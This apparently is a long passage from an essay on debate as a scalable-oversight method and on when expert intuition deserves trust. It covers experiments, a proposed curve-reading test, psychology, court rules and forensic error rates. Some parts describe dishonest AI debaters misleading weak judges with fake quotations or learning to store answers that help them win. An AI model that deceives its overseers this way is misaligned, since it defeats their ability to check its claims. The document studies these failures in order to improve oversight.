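In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested judges that lacked the expertise to answer most of the questions themselves. They gave pairs of models difficult multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level, and kept the 620 on which the two disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two much smaller models, which on their own chose the correct answer only 19.6% of the time.

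After a debate in which each expert defended its original answer, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, no better than if they had chosen between the two experts at random. Accuracy was 57.0% when the judges read arguments the two experts had made without responding to each other. It rose to 62.1% when the experts worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their minds.

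The last figure is little evidence of the judges' ability, because the experts nearly always ended up agreeing. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method therefore depends on experts who sincerely look for the truth. Jiang and colleagues assume that they do, but acknowledge that dishonest models would undermine the method as much as they would undermine debate. The experts also sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. A judge who ignored every argument and always sided with the more accurate model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, which is more often on average than judges were with any of these methods.

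In this experiment, as in the leaked-data case, the judge lacks the expertise, its first guess is usually wrong, and adversarial debate does no better than chance. But the cause may be different. An expert can derive the answers to many of the questions step by step, and such a small judge may have been unable to follow a derivation that a better judge could have checked. The experimenters did not sort the questions by whether the experts could justify the deciding step, so nobody can tell how many of the failures involved tacit judgment.

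### Questions without an answer key

Experimenters who study taste directly cannot measure the judge's accuracy, because they have no correct answers to compare against. The 145 questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* were mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether to break the law to keep a promise. The experiment could therefore test whether sincerity helps a debater persuade, but not whether the judge reached the right conclusion.

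Kenton and colleagues want to extend debate to such fuzzy tasks. They suggest measuring progress against the verdicts of a more powerful AI judge that isn't used in training, treating those verdicts as the right answers. This could detect a model that fools a weak judge with bold type and fake quotations. It would work less well where the stronger judge finds the same wrong answer plausible. If the stronger judge also accepted the lab's gain as real, it would mark the honest debater wrong, and the researchers would count the weak judge's mistake as a success.

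Elasky and colleagues also want to move towards tasks such as designing experiments and steering research, but say they are still unsure whether their results will carry over.

### How to test tacit judgment directly

None of these experiments tests tacit judgment on its own. In those with reliable answers, either a competent judge could check the step that decided the question, or there is no record of whether one could. The debates on subjective questions had no reliable answers. A direct test needs questions with known answers where only the expert can judge the deciding step, and the leaked-data case suggests a way to build such a test.

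The experimenters would train several hundred small models, mixing test problems into the training data for some. They would then know which gains were real and which came from leaked test problems. The debaters would be engineers who have watched many training runs. Before any debates, each would classify a separate set of curves alone, and only those who did clearly better than chance would take part. If too few engineers passed, the experimenters could switch to another perceptual skill whose results they can confirm, such as sexing chicks from photographs.

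The experimenters would also have to check that the judgment is tacit. Chick sexing seemed tacit until researchers wrote a single page of instructions for it. The experimenters could ask the engineers to write down everything they look for, then give the notes to people who have never trained a model. If the notes make those people nearly as accurate as the engineers, the skill can be put into words and the test needs harder curves.

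To choose the cases, the experimenters would ask other laypeople whether each gain looks real. They would keep the leaks that most people take for real gains, and include an equal number of real gains that also look real. Without those real gains, judges could do well by picking whichever answer sounds wrong. For the same reason, no judge should see more than two cases or learn whether earlier verdicts were correct.

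In each debate, one engineer would argue that the gain is real and the other that it is a leak, and each would earn a bonus only for winning. They would need plenty of practice, with feedback on which arguments work. Otherwise the judges might succeed because the dishonest engineers lie badly, as GPT-4 did in the debates about stories.

A suitable measure of the result is

*J* = share of leaks that judges call leaks − share of real gains that judges call leaks

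Youden's *J* is 0 for a judge who always says "real" or tosses a coin, and 1 for a perfect judge. Elasky and colleagues used it to check that their judges had not just become readier to reject solutions. If judges cannot tell a true claim about a curve from a false one, *J* should be close to 0 however long the debate lasts. With 200 debates about leaks and 200 about real gains, each before a different judge, the standard error would be at most 0.05, so a true value of 0.15 would usually be distinguishable from chance.

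The same cases should then go to new judges, but this time either debater could give the model the first part of a test problem and have it complete the rest, as in the experiment that exposed the leak in Qwen2.5. Nothing else would change, including the curves, the engineers and the judges' lack of experience. If *J* is near 0 without the demonstration and high with it, the judges' inability to check explains the failure. If *J* is low in both versions, the debates have some other problem, such as confusing arguments or inattentive judges.

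Judges might also do better than chance without the demonstration. To find out why, the experimenters could have someone who doesn't know the right answers rewrite every speech in the same flat style. If *J* then falls to 0, the judges had been responding to how the honest engineers spoke, and an AI system trained to win debates could learn to imitate that way of speaking.

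## When expert intuition and taste are reliable

The proposed test of tacit judgment would admit only engineers who had already read training curves better than chance. In a real debate, often nobody has checked whether the debater can do this. A debater can sincerely believe that a curve indicates a leak and be wrong, so recognising sincerity helps the judge only if judgments of that kind tend to be right.

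### A regular environment and practice with feedback

Two schools of psychologists long held opposite attitudes to expert intuition. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who made good decisions under time pressure without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. The two worked together for several years and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition and develops only under two conditions:

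1. The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next.
2. The person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature and a few opposite to the signs of infection in adults. Stock picking fails the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict it. Long-range political forecasting fails it too, and the experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for years did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

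Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. The patients did fall ill, because he infected them by not washing his hands between examinations. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

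An expert's confidence is weak evidence of the kind of environment that produced it. People feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it is poor, and they can't tell a skilled intuition from a lucky guess by how it feels. Experts are also skilled at only some of the tasks in their job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be bad at noticing fraud. The judge in a debate therefore has to ask whether a debater is skilled at the particular kind of judgment in dispute, which general brilliance does not establish.

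The training curve probably meets the first condition, since a model that is recalling answers learns differently from one that is working them out. Whether it meets the second depends on what the lab did after engineers read earlier curves. If the lab searched the training data whenever an engineer suspected a leak, and also for some runs that looked fine, the engineer would have learned from both false alarms and missed leaks. But if the lab just threw out suspicious runs, the engineer would remember many leaks that nobody had confirmed.

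### Experimental intuition and the experimenter's regress

Experimenters develop a similar feel for whether their equipment is working. Harry Collins studied builders of TEA lasers, who could test that feeling at once because a working laser produces a beam that can burn things. Scientists looking for something that nobody has ever detected have no such test. They need a good detector to find out whether the thing exists, but to find out whether the detector is good, they need to know whether it should be detecting anything. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

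His main example was the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space and time predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had found them. His detectors were aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne that should vibrate very slightly when a wave passed. To rule out local disturbances, he looked for moments when two detectors about 1,000 kilometres apart responded at the same time. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. But Weber could reply that their detectors were less sensitive or differed from his in some way that mattered.

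When Collins interviewed scientists in the field, they disagreed about which of the other groups' experiments were any good. Even as experts, they based their opinions partly on an experimenter's reputation and personality, the prestige of the university and the way the results were presented. A lay judge faced with two confident readings of a training curve would also have little else to go on.

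Weber's critics tried to escape the circle by feeding pulses of known energy into their detectors. Their method of analysis picked out these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that a real wave might have a different shape that his method would detect better. Collins concluded that the calibration could not settle the matter by itself, because it depended on the assumption that real waves resembled the artificial pulses.

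The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). He pointed out that critics had also analysed their own data with Weber's preferred method and still found nothing. An error in Weber's computer program had created false coincidences. Weber had also reported that his detector and another group's had responded together, but he had mixed up the time zones and was comparing signals recorded about four hours apart.

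The time-zone error is especially useful for debate, because a judge who knows nothing about detectors can see that something is wrong with a method that finds simultaneous signals in recordings made hours apart. Weber's opponents made progress by moving the argument from who had the better detector to mistakes an outsider could understand, though Collins may be right that no single test compelled Weber to give in. By the mid-1970s almost all physicists had rejected Weber's results. The LIGO observatory first detected gravitational waves in 2015, and they were far too weak for Weber's cylinders to register.

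Weber had decades of experience with sensitive equipment, but nobody could tell him which of his signals were gravitational waves, so he could not have learned to recognise one. Experimental intuition deserves much more trust when it concerns a familiar fault that someone can later confirm by opening the machine.

### Beauty as a guide in physics

Physicists have often treated the elegance of a theory as evidence for it. In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that combined quantum mechanics with special relativity. Its extra solutions seemed to make no physical sense, but they turned out to describe the positron, which Carl Anderson discovered in 1932. In 1958 Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann published a theory of the weak nuclear force that several experiments contradicted. A judge who looked only at the measurements would have decided against them, but they found the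 theory so simple and general that they suggested the experiments were wrong, and they were right.

Beautiful ideas have also failed. Johannes Kepler first tried to explain the spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids inside one another. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a single mathematical structure for three of the four fundamental forces. It implied that protons should occasionally decay, but physicists watching huge tanks of water during the 1980s did not see the decays that the simplest version predicted.

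Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that a taste for beauty has led her own field, theoretical physics, astray. One of her main examples is supersymmetry, the theory that every known type of particle has a partner. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find these partners because, without them, the mass of the Higgs boson would depend on an extremely precise cancellation between large numbers, which struck them as unnatural. The collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 but has found no partners. The partners might still exist at higher energies, so the experiment counts more heavily against the physicists' sense of what was natural than against supersymmetry.

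Lists of examples cannot show how reliably a theory's beauty indicates its truth, because people retell the successes and forget most of the elegant theories that failed. A fair test would need theories that physicists had rated for elegance before anyone tested them.

In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher James McAllister proposes that scientists come to find beautiful whatever features their successful theories have had, a process he calls aesthetic induction. If he is right, taste might still follow the truth to some extent, because it would summarize past results, much like the nurse's sense that a baby is ill. It should work well as long as new discoveries resemble old ones. Kepler's ellipses looked ugly to astronomers because circular motion had given them fairly accurate predictions for centuries. Quantum theory offended many physicists because it gave up determinism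 and could not be pictured, but later generations, who grew up with its successes, minded less.

If McAllister is right, beauty is least reliable when the truth is of an unfamiliar kind, which is often when the true answer sounds wrong. Feedback in fundamental physics is also very slow. Theorists worked on supersymmetry from the early 1970s, but the collider began high-energy collisions only in 2010. A physicist may see only a few experimental tests of such theories in a career, whereas a mathematician who distrusts an ugly step in a proof may find the mistake the same afternoon.

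### Research taste among human experts

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice measured how consistently experts judge research by sending some submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) cites an agreement rate of 75.8% for the 2021 conference. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. With 75.8% agreement and the same acceptance rate, each committee would reject about half of the papers that the other accepted.

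Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked how often the papers had been cited. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with citations among the accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores were cited more. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. A reviewer's sense that a project is weak may therefore deserve more trust than a sense that it will be important.

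Researchers do better at predicting which published results will hold up. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 of the findings replicated. Other researchers had traded bets on the outcomes beforehand, and the market price favoured the correct outcome for 18 of the 21. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) combined four projects of this kind and found that the markets were right about 73% of 103 studies.

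People who are not experts have some of this skill too. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) described 27 social science findings to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology, who predicted correctly 59% of the time whether each would replicate. When the researchers also told participants how strong the original evidence was, accuracy rose to 67%. These figures are for individuals, so they are not directly comparable with those for markets, which combine many opinions. But they suggest that experts get part of their accuracy from ordinary plausibility and from statistics that they could show to the judge. In a debate over a true finding that sounds wrong, plausibility would favor the wrong side.

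Predicting which of two new methods will work better is harder. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. The researchers read descriptions of two competing methods from a published paper, with the results removed, and predicted which had won on more of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests). Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs, about the same as chance. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, raised accuracy to 60%.

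The individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. But if five people toss coins, each will match the majority about 69% of the time, because their own toss counts towards it. The experts therefore agreed only slightly more than chance would produce, and the opinions they shared did not help. They often wrongly expected methods with complicated mathematics to work. Experts evidently make plausible mistakes too, and these may differ from a layperson's.

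The experts spent only about nine minutes on each prediction, far less than they would spend choosing their own next project. Still, Kahneman and Klein would have expected the poor result, because researchers complete only a few projects a year and rarely learn whether the ideas they turned down would have worked.

### How well AI systems predict results

An AI system can get far more feedback of this kind than a person gets in a career. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it look up related papers. It then picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after the model's training data ended. On the 45 pairs that the experts also judged, the system picked correctly in 29 and the experts' majority vote in 22. The sample is small, but the system was scored more strictly, because it had to pick the same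 method when the order of the two was swapped. It also picked correctly in 63.6% of 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out.

Psychologists have seen the same pattern with much simpler methods. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared expert judgments, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, with predictions from a formula or statistical rule. The mechanical method was clearly better in 63 of the studies and the experts in only 8. Formulas have an advantage when cues are weak because they detect the cues and weigh them the same way every time. An outcome may therefore be predictable even when experts predict it poorly.

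In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model to answer the more specific question of which of two ideas would score higher on one named benchmark. The model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it was right 77.1% of the time. GPT-5, without this training, was right 61.1% of the time. Random answers would have scored 25%, because the model had to pick the right idea with the ideas shown in both orders.

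The small model's skill was also uneven across fields. It had learned from comparisons in language processing, and its accuracy fell to 45.7% on benchmarks from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. That is still better than random answers, but a lab that expected 77.1% accuracy outside language processing would be badly mistaken.

Both groups also found that models predicted best when they gave no reasons. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 reached 77.0% when it learned only from the outcomes, but stayed at about 48% when it learned to write out its reasoning first. Mule and colleagues used trial and error to train models to reason before answering, and most of these reached between 69% and 73%. One drifted towards superficial explanations, such as that an idea was better because it was more recent, even when the descriptions contained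 no dates. If a debate made such a model defend its prediction, the judge would get weak reasons for a prediction that was usually right.

Besides predicting from descriptions, research taste includes deciding which experiment to run next and what its result means. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on these decisions in eight machine learning problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model being tested planned each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same second AI system wrote the code in every run. The goal was a high measured score with little computing time. Each model was compared with the best of at least two human experts on each problem.

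The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), where a figure of 2 would mean reaching the same score with half the computing time. Among leading models, this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. Intuition should be good in these conditions, so their result is strong evidence about tuning a training run, but weaker evidence about choosing a research programme that will take years to produce results.

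In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Separate AI systems then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

The agents' predictions were more accurate than a forecast based only on how often the experiments for the other papers had passed. Kanke scored both by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if not), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, and the simpler forecast scored 0.240.

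The agents' rankings were less useful. The experiment an agent ranked first was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but picking the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well. The auditors were also AI models, and like the models they were assessing, they tended to prefer obvious follow-ups to the original paper. Kanke had no human judgments to compare with theirs, so even the 38% may partly reflect a preference that AI models share. Evidently an agent can be good at predicting an experiment's result without being good at judging whether the experiment is worth running.

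### Predicting what researchers will cite

Some of the highest accuracies come from experiments that define success differently. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell which of two papers from the same field and period had received more citations. They used about 720,000 pairs, and their best model was right 82.7% of the time when it read only titles, abstracts and dates. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without this training.

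The trained model did just as well on papers from 2025, which it had not seen in training. It also predicted which papers got higher review scores at a machine learning conference (88.5% accuracy) and which attracted more attention online (86.3%). These tests show that it learned something general about how people respond to research, but a paper can get citations, high review scores and online attention without being correct. Tong and colleagues describe citations as an imperfect signal, mainly because some influential papers gain recognition late. They then used one of their models to train another to propose research ideas. Three other language models rated its ideas higher than those it proposed before training, but nobody carried the ideas out.

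In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They then measured how closely the proposals matched the papers that researchers published in the same areas in 2026. As a human standard, they measured how closely those papers matched one another. The proposals reached 26% of this standard for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. The proposals matched the problems that researchers worked on far more often than the methods.

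A low match could mean that the models had better ideas than the researchers. To test this, eleven reviewers rated the expected success of 192 proposals and papers from 0 to 100, without being told which were AI-generated. They gave the AI proposals 50 and the human papers 71. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, at 47, which suggests that most were not overlooked opportunities. However, the reviewers recognised 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so their opinion of AI may have affected the ratings, and nobody tested whether their predictions of success were right.

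Matching the community did not guarantee quality either. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received the reviewers' lowest ratings. Most of the other models were small or inexpensive, and the leading systems of 2026 might do better.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, showed eight models a project's goals and results and two possible next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and one adapted from a similar paper. The models consistently chose the authors' option in 45.0% to 67.5% of cases. In a small trial with people, who saw each pair in only one order, 61.1% of choices matched the authors'. Trehan and Chopra treat these figures as describing preferences rather than correctness, since the project's authors might have been wrong about what to do next. They also object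 to measuring quality by citations, which depend heavily on an author's visibility and the prestige of the journal or conference.

Evidence from replication supports their objection. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) examined studies that other teams had tried to replicate, drawn from psychology, economics and general science journals. Those that failed to replicate had been cited more than those that succeeded, and the gap remained after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations to the failed studies mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to more interesting results. Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi (2023) used a machine learning model to estimate how likely thousands of psychology papers were to replicate, and found no relationship between those estimates and citations.

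The difference matters most when many people believe the same plausible mistake. If the lab in the leaked-data case published its new training method, other researchers might cite the paper hundreds of times before anyone searched the training data for test problems. A model that predicted those citations would have an excellent record at predicting citations. A judge who trusted the model about the gain because of that record would side with the dishonest debater.

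## Judging the expert instead of the step

A judge who cannot tell whether a curve's shape comes from leaked test data may still be able to find out how often a particular source has been right about such curves. If the lab has kept old curves, the source's reading of each one and the results of later searches through the training data, anyone can compare the readings with the results. The debaters can then continue the recursion, which had stopped at the claim about the curve, by arguing about this record. If they disagree about the source's success rate, one of them can point to a single entry that the judge can check.

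The lab can do this by showing the source some curves that the source has never seen and recording its answers. It does not need the source's memories of its training, which a model does not keep.

### How reliable the source has to be

Suppose the judge is again 80% sure that the gain is real, but a source with no stake in the debate says it comes from a leak. On comparable cases, this source has been right 85% of the time, both for leaks and for real gains. Among 100 such gains, 20 come from leaks, and the source identifies 17 of them. The other 80 are real, and the source wrongly calls 12 of them leaks. The source is therefore right in 17 of the 29 cases where it reports a leak, or about 59%. Its report raises the probability of a leak from 20% to about 59%, so the judge should change the verdict.

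A source that is right 75% of the time would recognise 15 of the leaks and raise 20 false alarms. Only 15 of its 35 reports of a leak, or about 43%, would be right, so the judge should still say "real", but with much less confidence than before.

The judge starts out 80% confident in the plausible answer, so a source has to be right more than 80% of the time to overturn it. More surprising truths need more reliable sources. If 95% of such gains were real, a report of a leak from a source that is right 85% of the time would raise the chance of a leak only from 5% to 23%.

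A single success rate can also mislead, because a source that calls every gain real is right 80% of the time without any skill. The judge needs two figures: *h*, the share of leaks that the source recognises, and *f*, the share of real gains that it wrongly calls leaks. Then, when the source reports a leak,

chance of a leak = 0.2 × *h* ÷ (0.2 × *h* + 0.8 × *f*)

| Leaks recognised (*h*) | Real gains wrongly called leaks (*f*) | Chance of a leak when the source reports one |
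|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 59% |
| 75% | 25% | 43% |
| 60% | 5% | 75% |
| 95% | 25% | 49% |

A source that misses many leaks but seldom raises false alarms is more useful here than one that catches nearly every leak but often raises false alarms.

The record also has to be long. A source that has been right in 17 of 20 cases could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 62% to 97%. Few engineers have read hundreds of curves whose causes were later established. An AI system can read that many in an afternoon, if the lab has them.

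### Readings made before anyone takes a side

A judge cannot always decide which debater to trust by comparing their track records, because the debaters are often two copies of the same model and so have the same record. Both can truthfully say that their readings are right 85% of the time, even though one of them is being rewarded for denying its own reading. Human debaters might have different records, but if the organisers assign sides at random, the one with the better record will defend the false answer half the time. Letting the debaters choose sides does not help if they have learned to choose whichever side the judge will accept.

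The judge needs a reading from before the debate, which the lab could collect as follows:

1. It shows the model the curve, without mentioning a debate or what anyone else thinks of the gain, and asks how likely a leak is.
2. It stores the answer where neither debater can change it.
3. It asks the same question about several hundred old curves whose causes it has since established, and which the model did not see in training.
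4. Only then does it assign sides. Either debater may cite the stored answer and the record.

The dishonest debater can still say anything about curves, but it can't alter a stored answer. If the model has real skill, the stored answers differ between leaks and real gains. The judge then has evidence that depends on the truth, so the plausible answer is no longer automatically the best guess.

The debaters can then argue about whether the old cases resemble the new one. The dishonest debater might object that the record covers mostly small models, and the honest one can count how often the source was right about the large ones. A judge can follow that argument. A debater could also keep dividing the record until some subset looked bad, so the lab should set the categories in advance.

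The stored answers must not affect which debater is rewarded. Otherwise the model would learn to store whatever helps it win later, often the judge's own opinion. The record also applies to only one version of the model. Training that version to debate may change how it reads curves or what it reports, so the lab should keep a frozen copy for the readings.

### What a novice can find out about two experts

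Philosophers have studied the judge's position for some time. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert, and listed five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- track records.

Arguments can help a novice decide which expert to trust, even if the novice cannot assess their premises. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps failing to, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that a well-coached witness can look just as fluent, and a trained debater is in effect a well-coached witness. In the leaked-data debate, for example, the dishonest side always has a reply.

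Evidence of bias is easier for an outsider to get. Goldman cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit bodies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But a zero-sum debate gives both debaters equal and opposite reasons to mislead, so the judge cannot use their interests to decide whom to believe. Those interests do give the judge a reason to prefer a reading made before the debate.

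Credentials rest in the end on agreement with whoever awarded them, and agreement may be worth nothing. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. To see what a follower's opinion adds, let H be the claim in dispute, and suppose that X believes it and Y agrees. The weight of Y's opinion is the ratio

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

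If Y is as likely to agree with X when H is false as when H is true, this ratio is 1 and the novice learns nothing from Y. This holds even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases.

In the leaked-data case, asking a second copy of the model that makes the same mistakes leaves the chance of a leak at 59%. If a second source that is also right 85% of the time, with errors independent of the first's, agreed that there was a leak, the chance would rise to about 89%. The lab therefore learns more from a different kind of source than from asking the same one again.

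Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. But if only experts can answer the questions in a field, how can a novice tell which past answers were right? Goldman replies that outsiders may be unable to check an answer at one time but able to check it later. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Similarly, outsiders can't check an expert's claim that "this gain is an artefact" until somebody finds the test problems in the training data.

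Many of Goldman's examples, such as finding the one medicine among thousands that cures a patient, have so many possible answers that luck is not a serious explanation for a correct one. The question about the leak has only two answers, so a few successes prove little. Goldman also points out that a juror cannot look up the track records of rival witnesses, but a lab can build a track record before it needs one.

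### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

In some fields, outsiders cannot tell whether the experts succeed, even indirectly. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field obvious if ordinary adults can see whether its experts succeed, as a mechanic's customers can when they try to start the car. A field is subtle if they cannot, as in number theory, where a good proof may look like machine-made garbage to an outsider. Outsiders can still trust a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. For example, nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and everyone can tell that reactors work. A cognitive island is a subtle field that has no such link to an obvious one. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples.

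Nguyen argues that expert advice can still help on a cognitive island, a subject where it takes expertise to recognize an expert, because people who already have some ability can find others who will improve it. But people choose advisers using their own judgment, so someone with bad judgment picks bad advisers, who confirm that judgment and make the next choice worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can start without laziness or bad faith.

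Reading training curves is not an island, because a layperson can understand what it means when a model completes a supposedly unseen test problem word for word. Predicting which method will score higher is similar. Judging whether a research question is worth several years' work is much closer to an island, since outsiders may be unable to tell whether the work succeeded even after it is finished. Nguyen suggests the name "cognitive swamp" for fields like high finance, where tests exist but are so obscure that the field behaves like an island for a while. Much of research taste may fall into this category.

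A lab could still have its senior researchers grade a model's past recommendations on such questions. The grades would look like a track record, but they would measure how often the model agrees with those researchers, who might share the judge's mistake.

### How American courts treat testimony from experience

Courts have had to turn these ideas into rules because juries regularly hear experts whose reasoning they cannot check. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping out unreliable scientific testimony. The Court suggested they ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between it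 and the data is too great.

Neither case settled what to do about experts who rely on experience. The U.S. Supreme Court did so in *Kumho Tire Company v. Carmichael* (1999). A minivan's tyre had burst and a passenger had died. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, had examined the tyre by sight and touch and concluded that it was defective. His rule was that a tyre like this one had a defect unless it showed at least two of four signs of misuse. It showed all four to some degree, but he judged none of them significant. When lawyers asked how he could tell a misused tyre from one that only looked misused, he repeatedly said his analysis was subjective. He also could not say whether the tyre had travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000.

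An appeals court had held that the *Daubert* questions did not apply to skill and experience. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude Carlson's testimony. It accepted that experts can draw sound conclusions from long experience, and that qualified people can often recognise misuse by looking at a tyre. But it questioned whether this expert could do so for this tyre, whose signs were small and ambiguous. Quoting *Joiner*, the justices said a court need not admit an opinion that connects to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning only because the expert says so. They also noted that nobody had argued Carlson would have given his former employer, Michelin, the same conclusion on the same grounds.

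The Court's purest example of expertise based on experience was a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. A judge might ask whether others in the field would recognise the tester's preparation as acceptable. The answer depends on the field's own standards, and the Court noted elsewhere that general acceptance means little in a field like astrology. A stronger test would be to give the tester 140 unlabelled bottles to tell apart. The Court allowed for something similar when it said judges may ask how often an engineer's experience-based method has produced errors.

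Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the side that calls an expert must now show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. According to the committee's notes on earlier changes to the rule, experience alone can be enough, but the witness must explain how it leads to the conclusion, and the judge must go beyond "taking the expert's word for it". The honest debater in the leaked-data case would struggle to give that explanation, as would a chick sexer who just knew that a bird was male.

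The committee's notes on the 2023 amendment offer such experts another way to qualify. They advise judges to obtain, where possible, an error rate estimated from studies of the method's accuracy. The notes published with the rule in the U.S. Code also list as a factor whether experts formed their opinions independently of the lawsuit or in order to testify. In an AI debate, storing a reading before assigning sides serves a similar purpose.

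*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the committee's reporter, describes a draft rule, stricter than the notes, that would have required forensic witnesses to prove their own proficiency with empirical evidence. The committee rejected it, partly because nobody could agree on what counted as forensic. The reporter had found overstatement by forensic experts in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. Even a strict rule would leave the jury with its hardest problem, choosing between opposing experts, because both can use reliable methods and the judge may let the jury hear both.

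### Measuring a skill without following the reasoning

Fingerprint examination shows how an error rate can take the place of an explanation. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that examiners use their expertise, rather than a numerical standard, to decide whether a print contains enough information to support a conclusion. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* recounts that some people once claimed the method had a "zero error rate" when experienced examiners used it, although systematic research on its accuracy had hardly begun.

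Researchers now run black-box studies, which measure how often experts are right without examining how they reach their decisions. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* describes the usual design. Researchers assemble pairs of samples, knowing which pairs share a source. Examiners judge the pairs without that knowledge, and the researchers count the errors. *Explosive detection canines in the field* applies the same design to sniffer dogs, which cannot give reasons, and their handlers.

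The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes one such study, in which 226 examiners made 12,279 decisions about palm prints, with a false positive rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. The examiners would evidently rather miss a match than declare a false one. A juror who knows nothing about skin ridges can therefore give their matches a good deal of weight, but should give less weight to their statements that two prints differ.

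Error rates for firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet, are much less consistent. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons, with an estimated false positive rate below 1% for both bullets and cartridge cases. A small number of examiners made most of the errors, so the average is a poor guide to any one examiner's accuracy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines a commercial proficiency test from 2023 in which examiners compared four bullets with one from a known gun. That gun had fired none of the four. One of the four came from an obviously different type of gun, and 98% of examiners ruled it out. On the other three, 19.2% of the answers were false matches.

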